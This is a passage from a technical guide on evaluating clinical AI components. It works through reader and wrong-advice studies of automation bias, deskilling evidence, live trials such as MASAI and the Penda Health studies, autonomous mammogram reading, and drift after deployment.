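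In the hip-fracture test, unusual bones made up 1.5% of cases, and the model was wrong on half of them. These errors accounted for 0.75 percentage points of the 2.5% overall error rate. In a bone disease clinic where 30% of patients had such bones, the same error rates for unusual and other bones would give an overall rate of about 16%.

The uncertainty is greater for ChatGPT Health. If one emergency in ten resembled the asthma and ketoacidosis cases and the rest resembled the textbook ones, the test's figures would imply that ChatGPT Health under-triages about 5% of emergencies. If half did, the figure would be 26%. The test did not measure how common each kind of emergency is, and the format of the answers may have distorted both error rates.

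A stress test covers only the changes and kinds of case its builder included, so even when a component passes, someone should examine its errors one by one, as the radiologist did in the hip-fracture audit.

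## Experiments on clinicians using AI advice

Many diagnostic systems rely on a clinician to catch the AI component's errors. If the component misses 10% of diseased cases and the clinician catches 80% of those misses, 2% of diseased cases remain undetected. If the clinician checks less carefully after seeing that the AI found nothing, and catches only 40% of the misses, the figure rises to 6%.

The reviewer can also wrongly dismiss correct flags. With both errors included, the share of diseased cases that the whole system misses is:

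miss rate × (1 − catch rate) + (1 − miss rate) × share of correct flags dismissed

If a component misses 10% of diseased cases, a reviewer who catches 40% of those misses but dismisses 5% of the correct flags leaves 6% + 4.5% = 10.5% of diseased cases undetected, slightly more than the component alone. The review may still be worthwhile if it removes many false alarms, but the builder can't count it as protection against misses.

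### Reader studies and wrong-advice experiments

In a *reader study*, clinicians judge the same cases with and without AI, often weeks apart so that they forget the first reading. The advice usually comes from a real component, so its errors fall on the cases that are hard for it, but a good component makes few errors to study. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) includes a trial in which pathologists diagnosed lung tissue in both conditions. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings. The pathologists' final diagnosis was right in 91% of all assisted readings, but in only 26 (22%) of those 120. A builder who used their overall accuracy as the catch rate (the share of AI errors that clinicians correct) would overestimate it about fourfold.

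The AI did not cause most of these failures. In 93 of the 120 readings the final diagnosis matched the AI's wrong one, but in 81 of those 93 the diagnosis without AI had also been wrong. This is another case of correlated errors, with a person as the second reader. In the other 12, the pathologists changed a correct diagnosis to the AI's wrong one. They were correct without AI in at most 39 of the 120 readings, so they abandoned at least 31% of their correct diagnoses.

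In a *wrong-advice experiment*, researchers plant errors in some of the advice and usually decide at random who sees them. This produces enough wrong advice to measure its effect, but the researchers choose how often the errors occur and which cases they affect. Many of these experiments use *vignettes*, short written descriptions of a patient.

### Following wrong advice

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation, as Sánchez recounts in *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026). The best-known medical experiment is by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (*Automation Bias in Mammography*, 2023), who asked 27 radiologists to assign mammograms to the standard categories of suspicion, with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

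| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Every mammogram came with an AI suggestion, so the gap combines the help from right advice with the harm from wrong advice. The experiment can't show how much better the radiologists would have done on those 12 mammograms without advice.

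An AI's failure to flag a cancer can also mislead the reader. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers judged 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. If an AI missed 10% of all cancers, readers with these sensitivities would also miss 29% of those cancers without the prompts and 61% with them, which is 2.9% and 6.1% of all cancers. The study was small and contained far more AI errors than a screening clinic would see, so these figures point to a risk but don't reliably estimate its size in practice.

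Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, ran a much larger experiment. They showed vignettes of patients with acute respiratory failure to 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were each to be a cause. Baseline accuracy, without AI, was 73.0%. It rose by 2.9 percentage points when clinicians saw a standard model's predictions and fell by 11.3 points when they saw predictions from a deliberately biased model. If both effects held in practice, clinicians would be more accurate without AI when more than about 20% of the AI's predictions were biased in this way, because 2.9 ÷ (2.9 + 11.3) = 0.20.

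Language-model advice can do similar harm. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in which 44 doctors in Pakistan worked through six vignettes with optional advice from GPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted serious errors in the advice on three vignettes. Those doctors scored 14.0 points lower on diagnostic reasoning than the others, after adjustment. That difference is averaged over all six vignettes, so if the errors lowered scores only on the three where they appeared, the drop there averaged about 28 points. Because the researchers wrote the errors themselves, GPT-4o's age matters less than usual. About 70% of participants in each group chose to consult the advice, according to NEJM Clinician.

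People may be bad at rejecting plausible advice from any source. Sánchez cites an experiment that attributed the same wrong advice to either an AI or a human expert, and doctors' accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases.

### Ignoring right advice

Clinicians can also reject good advice, which *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a statement by five radiology societies, calls algorithmic aversion. This may have happened in a late-2023 trial reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), which gave 50 US doctors up to six difficult cases. The median score was 76% for doctors with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, but the researchers had refined the prompt used for that test, while the doctors wrote their own and so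 may have seen worse answers. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and the trial is mainly of historical interest.

Later trials found more benefit. In 2026, 70 clinicians used an AI system built for collaboration in a test by Everett, Bunning and colleagues. The clinician and the AI assessed each case independently, and the AI then wrote a synthesis of both assessments. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), clinicians did better with the AI than with conventional resources, whether it gave the first or the second opinion, but clinicians and the AI together did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

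In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 dermatology physicians 16 questions each. After answering, the physicians saw the answer given by CORA, an AI assistant that cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The published counts imply that CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%, so the physicians were still less accurate with CORA's help than CORA was alone.

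| | CORA right (644 decisions) | CORA wrong (92 decisions) |
|---|---|---|
| Physician right before seeing its answer | 473 (73%) | 48 (52%) |
| Physician right afterwards | 577 (90%) | 31 (34%) |

The last column gives the catch rate. Physicians alone were right on 52% of the questions that CORA got wrong, well below their average, and this fell to 34% after they read its answer. But physicians lost more correct answers by not taking right advice than by following wrong advice. In 61 decisions, a physician started with a wrong answer and did not adopt CORA's right one, while in 17 a physician gave up a right answer after wrong advice. CORA ran on Llama-4 Scout, which is much weaker than today's leading models. A stronger model would make fewer errors, but physicians might catch a larger or smaller share of them.

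### What changes reliance on the advice

Experience helps in most of these experiments. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in the brain's arteries. Where the AI had marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings with or without AI. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found a similar pattern among trainees in breast imaging. Misleading AI output nearly halved early-stage residents' accuracy on cancers, while advanced residents' accuracy stayed about the same. Both studies were small, and in Dratsch's experiment even very experienced radiologists did badly when the AI's suggestions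 were wrong. If junior doctors work the night shifts, the builder needs to measure separately how often they catch the AI's errors.

Asking clinicians for their own opinion before they see the AI's prevents it from influencing their first opinion, but not their final one. All the physicians in Chanda's study answered first, and they still gave up 17 of the 48 correct answers that CORA contradicted. Clinicians in Everett's study improved whether they saw the AI's opinion before or after giving their own, so the evidence so far doesn't establish that either order is safer.

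Explanations have done little to help clinicians reject wrong advice. Jabbour and colleagues showed half of their participants which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model. The biased model lowered accuracy by 9.1 points with explanations and 11.3 points without them, a difference that could be due to chance. In the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Jabbour said that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. Explanations also add little to ordinary advice. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons whose accuracy on brain scans rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions and to 88.5% with explanations added.

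Citations can make wrong advice more persuasive. Chanda's physicians kept their own right answer in only 8 of 23 cases when they judged that at least one source supported CORA's wrong answer, compared with 23 of 25 when they judged that none did. They also accepted right answers more often with supporting citations, 77% of the time compared with 34%. The researchers did not assign the citations at random, and a physician who already found an answer convincing may have read its sources generously, so the citations may explain only part of these differences.

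Another option is to show clinicians how reliable each answer is. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a 2026 trial of this with 72 physicians trained in AI. All could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six vignettes, and its advice on three contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and a traffic-light signal for each answer, based on ratings from three language models of different families. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

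This is the most promising of the remedies, but the trial had no group with error-free advice, so it can't show how much of the harm the signals removed. The errors were also planted, and other models may recognise planted errors more easily than mistakes they would make themselves. A traffic light based only on a model's own confidence could be worse than none, because a model can be highly confident in a dangerous error, as in the psychiatric triage test.

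Every doctor in the GPT-4o trial had completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output, but this training did not prevent the harm. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so it cannot show whether the course reduced the harm.

### Detection without AI after its introduction

Regular use of AI may also weaken the skills clinicians need to review its output. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced software for detecting polyps. They compared only colonoscopies performed without the software, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 after, a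 drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The main objection to the study is that it was observational and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed capacity for patients on waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they had no data on how long doctors spent examining the bowel, so they can't rule out that a heavier workload led to quicker examinations.

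Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the colonoscopies done with AI, compared with 28.4% before the software was introduced. Either the software made up for only part of a real loss of skill, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find, and these figures can't show which. The researchers, replying to van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) and other correspondents, called their work hypothesis-generating and asked for rigorous trials.

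A longer study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), found no such decline. It analysed 4,712 matched patients over three years at one Japanese centre where half of the rooms had the software, and detection did not fall in the rooms without it. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes this as reassuring but notes that developers of the software were on the study team and that the study did not cover beginners, for whom retaining skills matters most.

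*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026) points out that, in the same Japanese data, doctors found larger adenomas more often in the rooms without AI, and invasive cancers more than twice as often. It suggests that the software may draw attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones. The patients were matched, not randomly assigned, so they may have differed in ways that the matching missed. Still, a builder should count dangerous lesions separately, because total detections could rise while detections of dangerous lesions fall.

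Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular practice with the AI switched off, and separate audits of performance with and without it. The builder should start measuring performance without AI before launch, since nobody can recover that baseline later.

### What to measure before relying on a reviewer

A builder needs these figures from the people who will do the review:

- The catch rate on diseased cases that this component actually missed, with its output on the screen.
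- The catch rate on the same cases without the AI, to show whether its output makes the reviewer less careful.
- The share of correct flags that reviewers dismiss, and the share of false alarms that they remove.
- The time reviewers spend on each case, and the share of cases that they open at all.

Suppose the error limit assumes that reviewers catch at least 80% of the component's misses. If they catch all 14 misses in a test, the builder can be 95% confident that their catch rate is above 80%, because reviewers with a rate of exactly 80% would catch all 14 only about 4% of the time (0.8¹⁴). Collecting 14 misses takes about 140 diseased cases if the component misses 10% of them, and about 1,400 if it misses 1%. Reviewers who catch 90% of misses would pass this test only 23% of the time. To pass four times out of five, they would need a test with roughly 80 misses that allows them to overlook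 some. Extra readings of the same cases do not count as extra cases, and neither do repeated runs of a language model.

Error frequency is the hardest condition to simulate. The AI was wrong in 30% of Dratsch's main test set and in half of the altered vignettes' sets, but in only 2.3% of the lung pathology readings. Participants who see many errors may become suspicious and catch more of them, while staff who have seen hundreds of correct answers in a row may stop checking. A test set with many cancers can also change a reader's own threshold, a concern raised in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*. The catch rate in such a test could therefore be higher or lower than in routine work.

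Participants also know that no patient will be harmed, and they often have more time than staff on a busy shift. Goh's doctors spent a median of almost nine minutes on each case with GPT-4. An hour-long experiment can't show how trust develops over months, and no vignette can show whether patients do better. Live trials can have limits too. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared doctors' notes in a live trial and found no sign that they had adopted the AI's assessments, but such a comparison can't show how many errors doctors would have caught unless the errors in the advice are known.

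A fully realistic test is rarely practical. At 1% prevalence, a component that misses 10% of diseased cases produces one miss per 1,000 cases, so 80 misses would require about 80,000 readings. A builder can start with a smaller test that contains extra misses and then, in routine use, have reviewers record their own opinion before they see the AI's output. Comparing the reviewer's opinion, the AI's output and the final decision with later confirmed diagnoses shows how often reviewers catch real misses, provided someone also follows up patients whom neither the reviewer nor the AI flagged.

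## Trials and comparative studies in live care

An accurate component may still not help patients, because its advice may arrive after the doctor has acted, or because treating the patient a day earlier may make no difference. Studies in live care measure what follows the advice, including what staff did, how long it took and what happened to patients. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) describes a trade-off in choosing which outcome to measure. A change in the death rate matters more than a change in doctors' decisions, but it is harder to trace to the AI because it has many other possible causes.

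In a prospective study published in 2024, Savage and colleagues evaluated AI that moves scans with suspected brain bleeds up the radiologists' queue. The detector was capable, but they measured little or no gain in the radiologists' accuracy or reporting time. Reordering saves no time if a radiologist opens every emergency scan on arrival. If six scans are waiting and each takes five minutes to read, moving the last one to the front gets it read 25 minutes sooner. Before buying such a component, a hospital can record for a month how long scans with bleeds wait and how many bleeds the first report misses.

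### What each design rules out

Researchers can credit a result to the component only if they know what would have happened without it. Common study designs differ in how well they establish this.

| Design | What it rules out | What can still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Randomise patients | Systematic differences between the patients in the two groups | Staff who treat both groups may apply what they learn from the AI to everyone |
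| Randomise clinicians or whole clinics | Staff choosing for themselves whether to use the AI; much of the carry-over between groups | With few clinicians or clinics, the groups can differ by chance |
| Compare users and non-users over the same period | Changes over time that affect both groups | Staff may use the AI for different patients, or the users may be better clinicians |
| Compare the same hospitals before and after | Fixed differences between hospitals | Anything else that changed, such as staffing, training or the mix of patients |
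| Follow one group that uses the AI | Nothing about its effect, though it can show whether the AI is practical to use | There is no comparison |

Randomising clinicians takes more patients than randomising patients, because one clinician's patients tend to have similar results. The required number grows by the *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (patients per clinician − 1) × correlation between one clinician's patients

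Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), planned a trial in Kenya that randomised clinicians, with about 90 patients each. They assumed a design effect of 1.5, which implies a correlation of about 0.006 between outcomes for patients of the same clinician. With that design effect, the 9,000 planned patients provide as much information as 6,000 patients randomised individually. If the trial had randomised its 16 clinics instead, with the same correlation within each clinic, the design effect would have been about 4 and the 9,000 patients would have provided as much information as about 2,200.

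### The MASAI and PRAIM mammography studies

European screening programmes usually have two radiologists read every mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this procedure or to screening with AI. According to Lund University, a risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram in the AI group, and the AI also marked suspicious areas for them. Earlier analyses, summarised by ecancer, found that screening with AI detected 29% more cancers and reduced reading work by 44%.

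Finding more cancers does not necessarily benefit the women screened, because some tumours grow so slowly that they would never cause symptoms, and treating them does only harm. The number of *interval cancers* is a better measure. These are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of the last round. If AI reduces their number, screening is catching tumours that would soon have been diagnosed anyway, often at a worse stage.

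Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported this outcome.

| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Interval cancers of stage T2 or above (larger tumours) | 38 | 48 |
| Interval cancers other than luminal A, the least aggressive type | 43 | 59 |
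| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial was designed to show that AI would not raise the interval cancer rate by more than 20%. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18, which met this criterion. ecancer described the result as a 12% reduction, but the data are also compatible with an increase of up to 18%. The smaller numbers of large and aggressive cancers are encouraging, though the researchers reported them only descriptively.

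The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant but easy to misread, because finding more cancers raises sensitivity even if the number of interval cancers doesn't fall. The published rates imply that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. Those extra detections alone would have raised sensitivity from 73.8% to about 78%. For every seven extra cancers found, there was only about one fewer interval cancer. Some of the other six may be cancers that the next screening round would have found, and earlier treatment may help those women. Others may be harmless, and two years of follow-up is not enough to distinguish the two groups.

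MASAI is nevertheless strong evidence for this use of AI, because it randomised the women and followed up those whose mammograms looked normal. It supports having one radiologist instead of two read the low-risk mammograms, but not having AI read them without a radiologist.

Germany's PRAIM study was larger and closer to routine practice, but it did not randomise the use of AI. The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* reports that the study covered 463,094 women at 12 sites, where 119 radiologists chose whether to use the AI. They used it for 260,739 women and found 6.7 cancers per 1,000, compared with 5.7 per 1,000 among women screened without it. They also recalled a slightly smaller share of the women screened with AI for further tests.

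A small bias in when radiologists chose to use the AI could produce the whole difference. The two groups together had about 2,900 detected cancers. If radiologists had used the AI more often when a mammogram looked suspicious, and this had moved only 114 of those cancers into the AI group, an AI with no effect would have appeared to raise detection by 17.6%. MASAI makes this explanation less likely because it found a similar benefit with randomised groups. PRAIM suggests that the benefit is not limited to the Swedish programme.

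### Deterioration alerts at RWJBarnabas

RWJBarnabas Health, a hospital group in New Jersey, reported a large benefit from the Epic Deterioration Index, a component that only produces a risk score. The index uses 31 items from a patient's record, such as vital signs and nursing assessments, and updates every 15 minutes. When the score passes 60, the system alerts the hospital's rapid response team on their phones (Pennic, 2026, *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*). The alert goes to people whose job is to act on it immediately, unlike a flag in a radiologist's queue.

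The study covered 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals. After the hospitals introduced the alerts, these patients' death rate fell from 23.1% to 18.6%, according to RWJBarnabas Health (2026). The share of stays with a rapid response call rose from 25.3% to 37.5%, while transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly.

The reported 18% reduction is in the odds of death, adjusted for patients' risk. The unadjusted odds fell by 24%, so differences between the earlier and later patients explain some of the improvement. An 18% reduction in the odds would lower the death rate from 23.1% to about 19.8%, or 33 fewer deaths per 1,000 high-risk patients, compared with 45 fewer in the raw figures.

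This was a before-and-after comparison. Besides adding the alerts, RWJBarnabas trained staff and made them more aware of deteriorating patients, and it credits the combination for the result. Stephen O'Mahony, the study's senior author, said the benefit was "not produced by an algorithm but by the partnership around the algorithm". A hospital that uses the same score without the training and the response team has no reason to expect the same benefit.

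The definition of a high-risk patient could also have affected the result. The score depends partly on nursing assessments, so if nurses recorded more assessments after the rollout, more of the milder cases might have passed the score of 60. Adding 242 such patients, none of whom died, to every 1,000 would lower the death rate from 23.1% to 18.6% without preventing any deaths. Risk adjustment would correct for this only if it captured how much milder those cases were.

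The number of extra calls is another reason for caution. Per 1,000 high-risk patients, about 122 more had a rapid response call and 33 fewer died. If the extra calls were the only cause of the drop in deaths, more than one in four of those calls would have saved a life, which seems high. Some of the benefit, though, may have come from calling the team earlier for patients who would have had a call anyway.

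A hospital that cannot randomise its alerts can use a *regression discontinuity*, which compares patients just below the alert threshold with those just above it. Patients who score 59 and 61 are about equally ill, but only the score of 61 triggers an alert. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* applied this design to the same Epic score on four general medicine units of one hospital. Its main outcome was escalations in care, which included rapid response calls. At RWJBarnabas, more calls were part of the intended response, so a builder should decide before the study whether a call counts as a success or a failure.

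### Language models in Kenyan clinics

The largest live studies of language models in diagnosis come from Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and are not physicians, treat most of its patients. As an officer fills in the record, a tool called AI Consult sends the notes to GPT-4o and displays a green, yellow or red signal. The officer has to acknowledge a red signal but can ignore the advice.

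In early 2025, Penda gave the tool to a random half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared visits with and without the tool, 39,849 in all. Physicians who did not know which clinicians had the tool rated the records of 5,666 visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it. The tool prevented one diagnostic error in about every 18 visits, which implies that the share of visits with such an error fell from roughly 35% to 29%. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the group with the tool and 4.3% in the group without it said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study, selected the physicians who rated the records and took part in the analysis.

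The system logged red warnings for both groups of clinicians but showed them only to those with the tool. In the first month, the clinicians with the tool left only slightly fewer warnings unresolved than those without it. Penda then coached the clinicians and told each one how they compared with their colleagues, and the gap widened. The model's advice had been good from the start, but the staff had not been acting on it.

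Agweyu and colleagues then ran an independently funded trial at 16 Penda clinics from April to July 2025. They randomised 103 clinical officers and followed 9,691 patients for 14 days. The main outcome was treatment failure, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care, and harm such as a missed diagnosis. It occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients with AI (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%).

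After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Adjustment probably reversed the direction of the difference because the officers in the two groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. One clinic contributed 585 patients without AI and 90 with it, while another contributed 401 without AI and 1,088 with it. The trial therefore rules out a large harm or benefit on this outcome, but not a small benefit.

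There are several possible reasons why fewer errors did not clearly lead to fewer failures:

- *The trial was too small for a modest effect.* The researchers planned it to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%. If failures fell by 16%, like the diagnostic errors in the earlier study, a trial would need about 83,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting it.
- *Most errors did not lead to a failure within 14 days.* Reviewers had found diagnostic errors in about a third of visits, but only 2% of patients had a treatment failure.
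- *Officers often did not follow good advice.* Experts rated 918 of 1,000 red warnings as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases and not at all in 232. This time there were no added incentives to use the tool.
- *Some officers without AI may have learned from it earlier.* The trial started four days after the first study ended, in the same network.

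### Better notes or better care

In the Kenyan trial, reviewers were more likely to consider the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the officer had used AI. But they were judging the officer's written record, which a language model can make more complete and consistent without making it a more accurate description of the patient.

Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, tested language model assistance at two clinics in Nigeria. Health workers examined 660 patients, wrote a plan for each and revised it after seeing a language model's comments. A physician then independently examined and treated each patient, and later judged the original and revised plans without knowing which was which. For ethical reasons, neither plan affected the patient's treatment.

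The workers changed the diagnosis in 41% of their notes and the prescriptions in 54%. Academic physicians who read a sample of the notes preferred the revised plans, but the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. The model led workers to drop malaria tests that would have been negative, but also to add urine and anaemia tests that turned out negative.

The workers followed about a third of the recommendations and were only slightly better than chance at choosing those that brought their plan closer to the physician's, so a builder could not have relied on them to filter out bad advice. But they knew a physician would treat the patient anyway, so they may have been less careful than with their own patients.

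The Nigerian result weakens the evidence for the 16% reduction in diagnostic errors at Penda, because the Penda ratings also came from written records. A builder who uses record review should also have a second clinician examine some of the patients in person and follow up on their outcomes.

### A chatbot that interviews patients

In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues tested Google's AMIE on 100 patients with upcoming urgent care appointments in Boston. AMIE interviewed each patient by text and suggested possible diagnoses, while a physician watched and could stop the conversation. No physician had to, but with only 100 conversations, the true rate of stops could plausibly be as high as about 3%. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) adds that the supervisors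 corrected or added to as many as six chats, so a conversation that wasn't stopped could still contain errors.

AMIE's list included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases. But the treating clinicians received the list before the appointment, and the final diagnosis came from the medical records eight weeks later. AMIE's suggestions could therefore have influenced the diagnoses used to score it. The clinic had already excluded emergencies, and the researchers excluded mental health complaints, so the study provides little evidence about the cases where a missed diagnosis is most dangerous.

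A randomised trial can also have a comparator that doesn't suit the builder's question. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) compares a chatbot that has minimal instructions with language-model agents that help patients prepare for an appointment. This comparison can show whether the extra design work is worthwhile, but not whether patients do better than they would without AI.

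### Mammograms that no radiologist reads

Vara, a company in Berlin, announced in September 2026 that it had received European certification for AI that can report a screening mammogram as normal without a radiologist reading it (Vara, 2026). At least one radiologist still reads every mammogram that the AI does not classify as clearly normal. Vara calls this a world first for breast screening. According to The Next Web, the company has not named the notified body that did the assessment. The FDA had already authorised an autonomous diagnostic system in 2018, IDx-DR, which detects diabetic retinopathy without a clinician interpreting the image.

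Vara cites PRAIM as the foundation for the certification, but in PRAIM radiologists read the mammograms with AI support. The study did not test what happens when nobody reads them. MASAI did not test this either, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram.

The builder needs to know what share of cancers the AI would clear, because so few women have cancer that even a program clearing mammograms at random would almost always be right. To show that this share is below 1%, the builder would have to test the AI on 299 cancers and find that it clears none, which would take mammograms from about 50,000 women if six in 1,000 have a detectable cancer.

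PRAIM's roughly 2,900 cancers would be more than enough for that calculation, but only if the radiologists looked equally carefully at every mammogram. If automation bias led them to look less closely at mammograms the AI had labelled normal, they may have missed the same cancers as the AI. The test therefore has to be a silent trial, in which radiologists don't see the AI's output, with two years of follow-up for interval cancers.

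A randomised trial of autonomous reading would be the strongest evidence, but it would need about 540,000 women to have an 80% chance of meeting MASAI's 20% non-inferiority margin if the interval cancer rates in the two groups were truly equal. MASAI met that margin partly because its AI group had fewer interval cancers. Had the two rates been equal, the upper confidence limit would have been about 35% and the trial would have missed it.

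Vara relies partly on a monitoring system that tracks each site's equipment, cancer detection and recall rates, and returns the site to full radiologist reading if they move outside set limits. This could quickly catch a gross failure, such as a new scanner whose images all look normal to the AI. Smaller losses are much harder to detect. A site that screens 30,000 women a year would find about 180 cancers, and chance typically moves that number up or down by 13, so reliably detecting a 10% loss would take about three years. Until there is direct evidence, a cautious programme could run the AI silently and have radiologists continue to read every mammogram it would have cleared.

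### Rare harms, cost and replaced models

Even large trials provide little evidence about rare harms. In the Kenyan trial, experts attributed no serious adverse event to the AI among 4,693 patients, which gives an upper bound of about one in 1,600 on the rate of such events. Penda sees more than 1,000 patients a day, so the result is compatible with the AI causing a serious harm every two days. Simulations for Agweyu and colleagues indicated that detecting a modest difference in hospital admissions and deaths could take more than 100,000 patients, and the team decided not to extend the trial.

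Running the AI cost $0.04 per patient in that trial, but the research was much more expensive because staff had to telephone thousands of patients twice and physicians had to judge each reported failure. Few vendors will pay for such research unless regulators or buyers ask for it, which helps explain why so few authorised devices have a registered trial.

Trial results also arrive late. MASAI's last participant enrolled in December 2022, and its interval cancer results appeared in January 2026. The Kenyan trial took about a year from the last enrolment to publication, and by then GPT-4o was several generations old. A newer model may give better advice, but the trial cannot show whether officers would follow that advice more often.

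Some of the evidence from a trial remains useful after the model is replaced. The Kenyan researchers plan to release the clinical notes, the AI's advice and the experts' ratings from 2,000 visits. A builder could run a newer model on the same notes and have experts compare its advice with GPT-4o's. If the new advice is at least as good, the next step is a smaller live study of how staff respond to it.

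A builder who plans to introduce a component in stages can also run a randomised comparison with little extra effort, by randomly choosing which clinicians receive it first. Penda did this in its first study and ran the AI silently for the other clinicians. The builder should choose the outcome to measure before assigning the groups, and follow up both groups in the same way, including patients for whom the AI raised no warning.

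## Evidence from systems in use: drift, updates, recalls and incidents

*Validation is not enough* points out that any test before release estimates a component's performance only under conditions like those of the test. After release, the patients, the data or the model can change and make the component more or less accurate. This change over time is called *drift*.

### What changes after release

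*Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* lists changes in patients, clinical practice, coding, equipment and workflow among the causes of drift. The table gives an invented example of each main kind.

| What changes | Example | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | A new walk-in clinic takes the mild cases that used to come to the emergency department | The remaining patients resemble one another more, so the component ranks them less well |
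| Equipment | The hospital replaces a scanner | Scores shift, and the old threshold produces too many or too few flags |
| Coding | The laboratory reports a blood test in new units | The component reads normal values as extreme ones |
| Treatment | Doctors start ordering a lactate test for every patient with a fever | The order is no longer a clue to sepsis |
| Model | The vendor retrains it | Any kind of error can become more or less common on the day of the switch |

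The model does not change in the first four rows, so a vendor's assurance that it has changed nothing does not rule out drift.

### Measured cases

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's mammography AI on 115,973 stored mammograms from five services of Britain's National Health Service. The AI detected 54.1% of cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first radiologist. The researchers then ran it on 9,266 live cases at 12 sites without affecting anyone's care. The live data differed enough from the stored data that the threshold needed recalibrating, so a programme that skipped this trial would have started with the wrong threshold.

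A change of equipment alone can alter an AI's performance. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* compared one AI's performance on images from three devices. Giving each device its own threshold reduced the number of flagged mammograms by nearly a third and improved screening performance. A clinic that replaces its mammography machine should therefore recheck the AI's threshold.

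*From model failure to system harm* cites two studies of drift over longer periods. In one, false positives increased and the PPV fell for a model used throughout the US Veterans Health Administration. The fall alone does not identify the cause, because a PPV can fall when the model becomes less accurate, when the condition becomes rarer, or when staff act on the flags and prevent the event. The other study found that models predicting acute kidney injury drifted unevenly and that updating could improve them.

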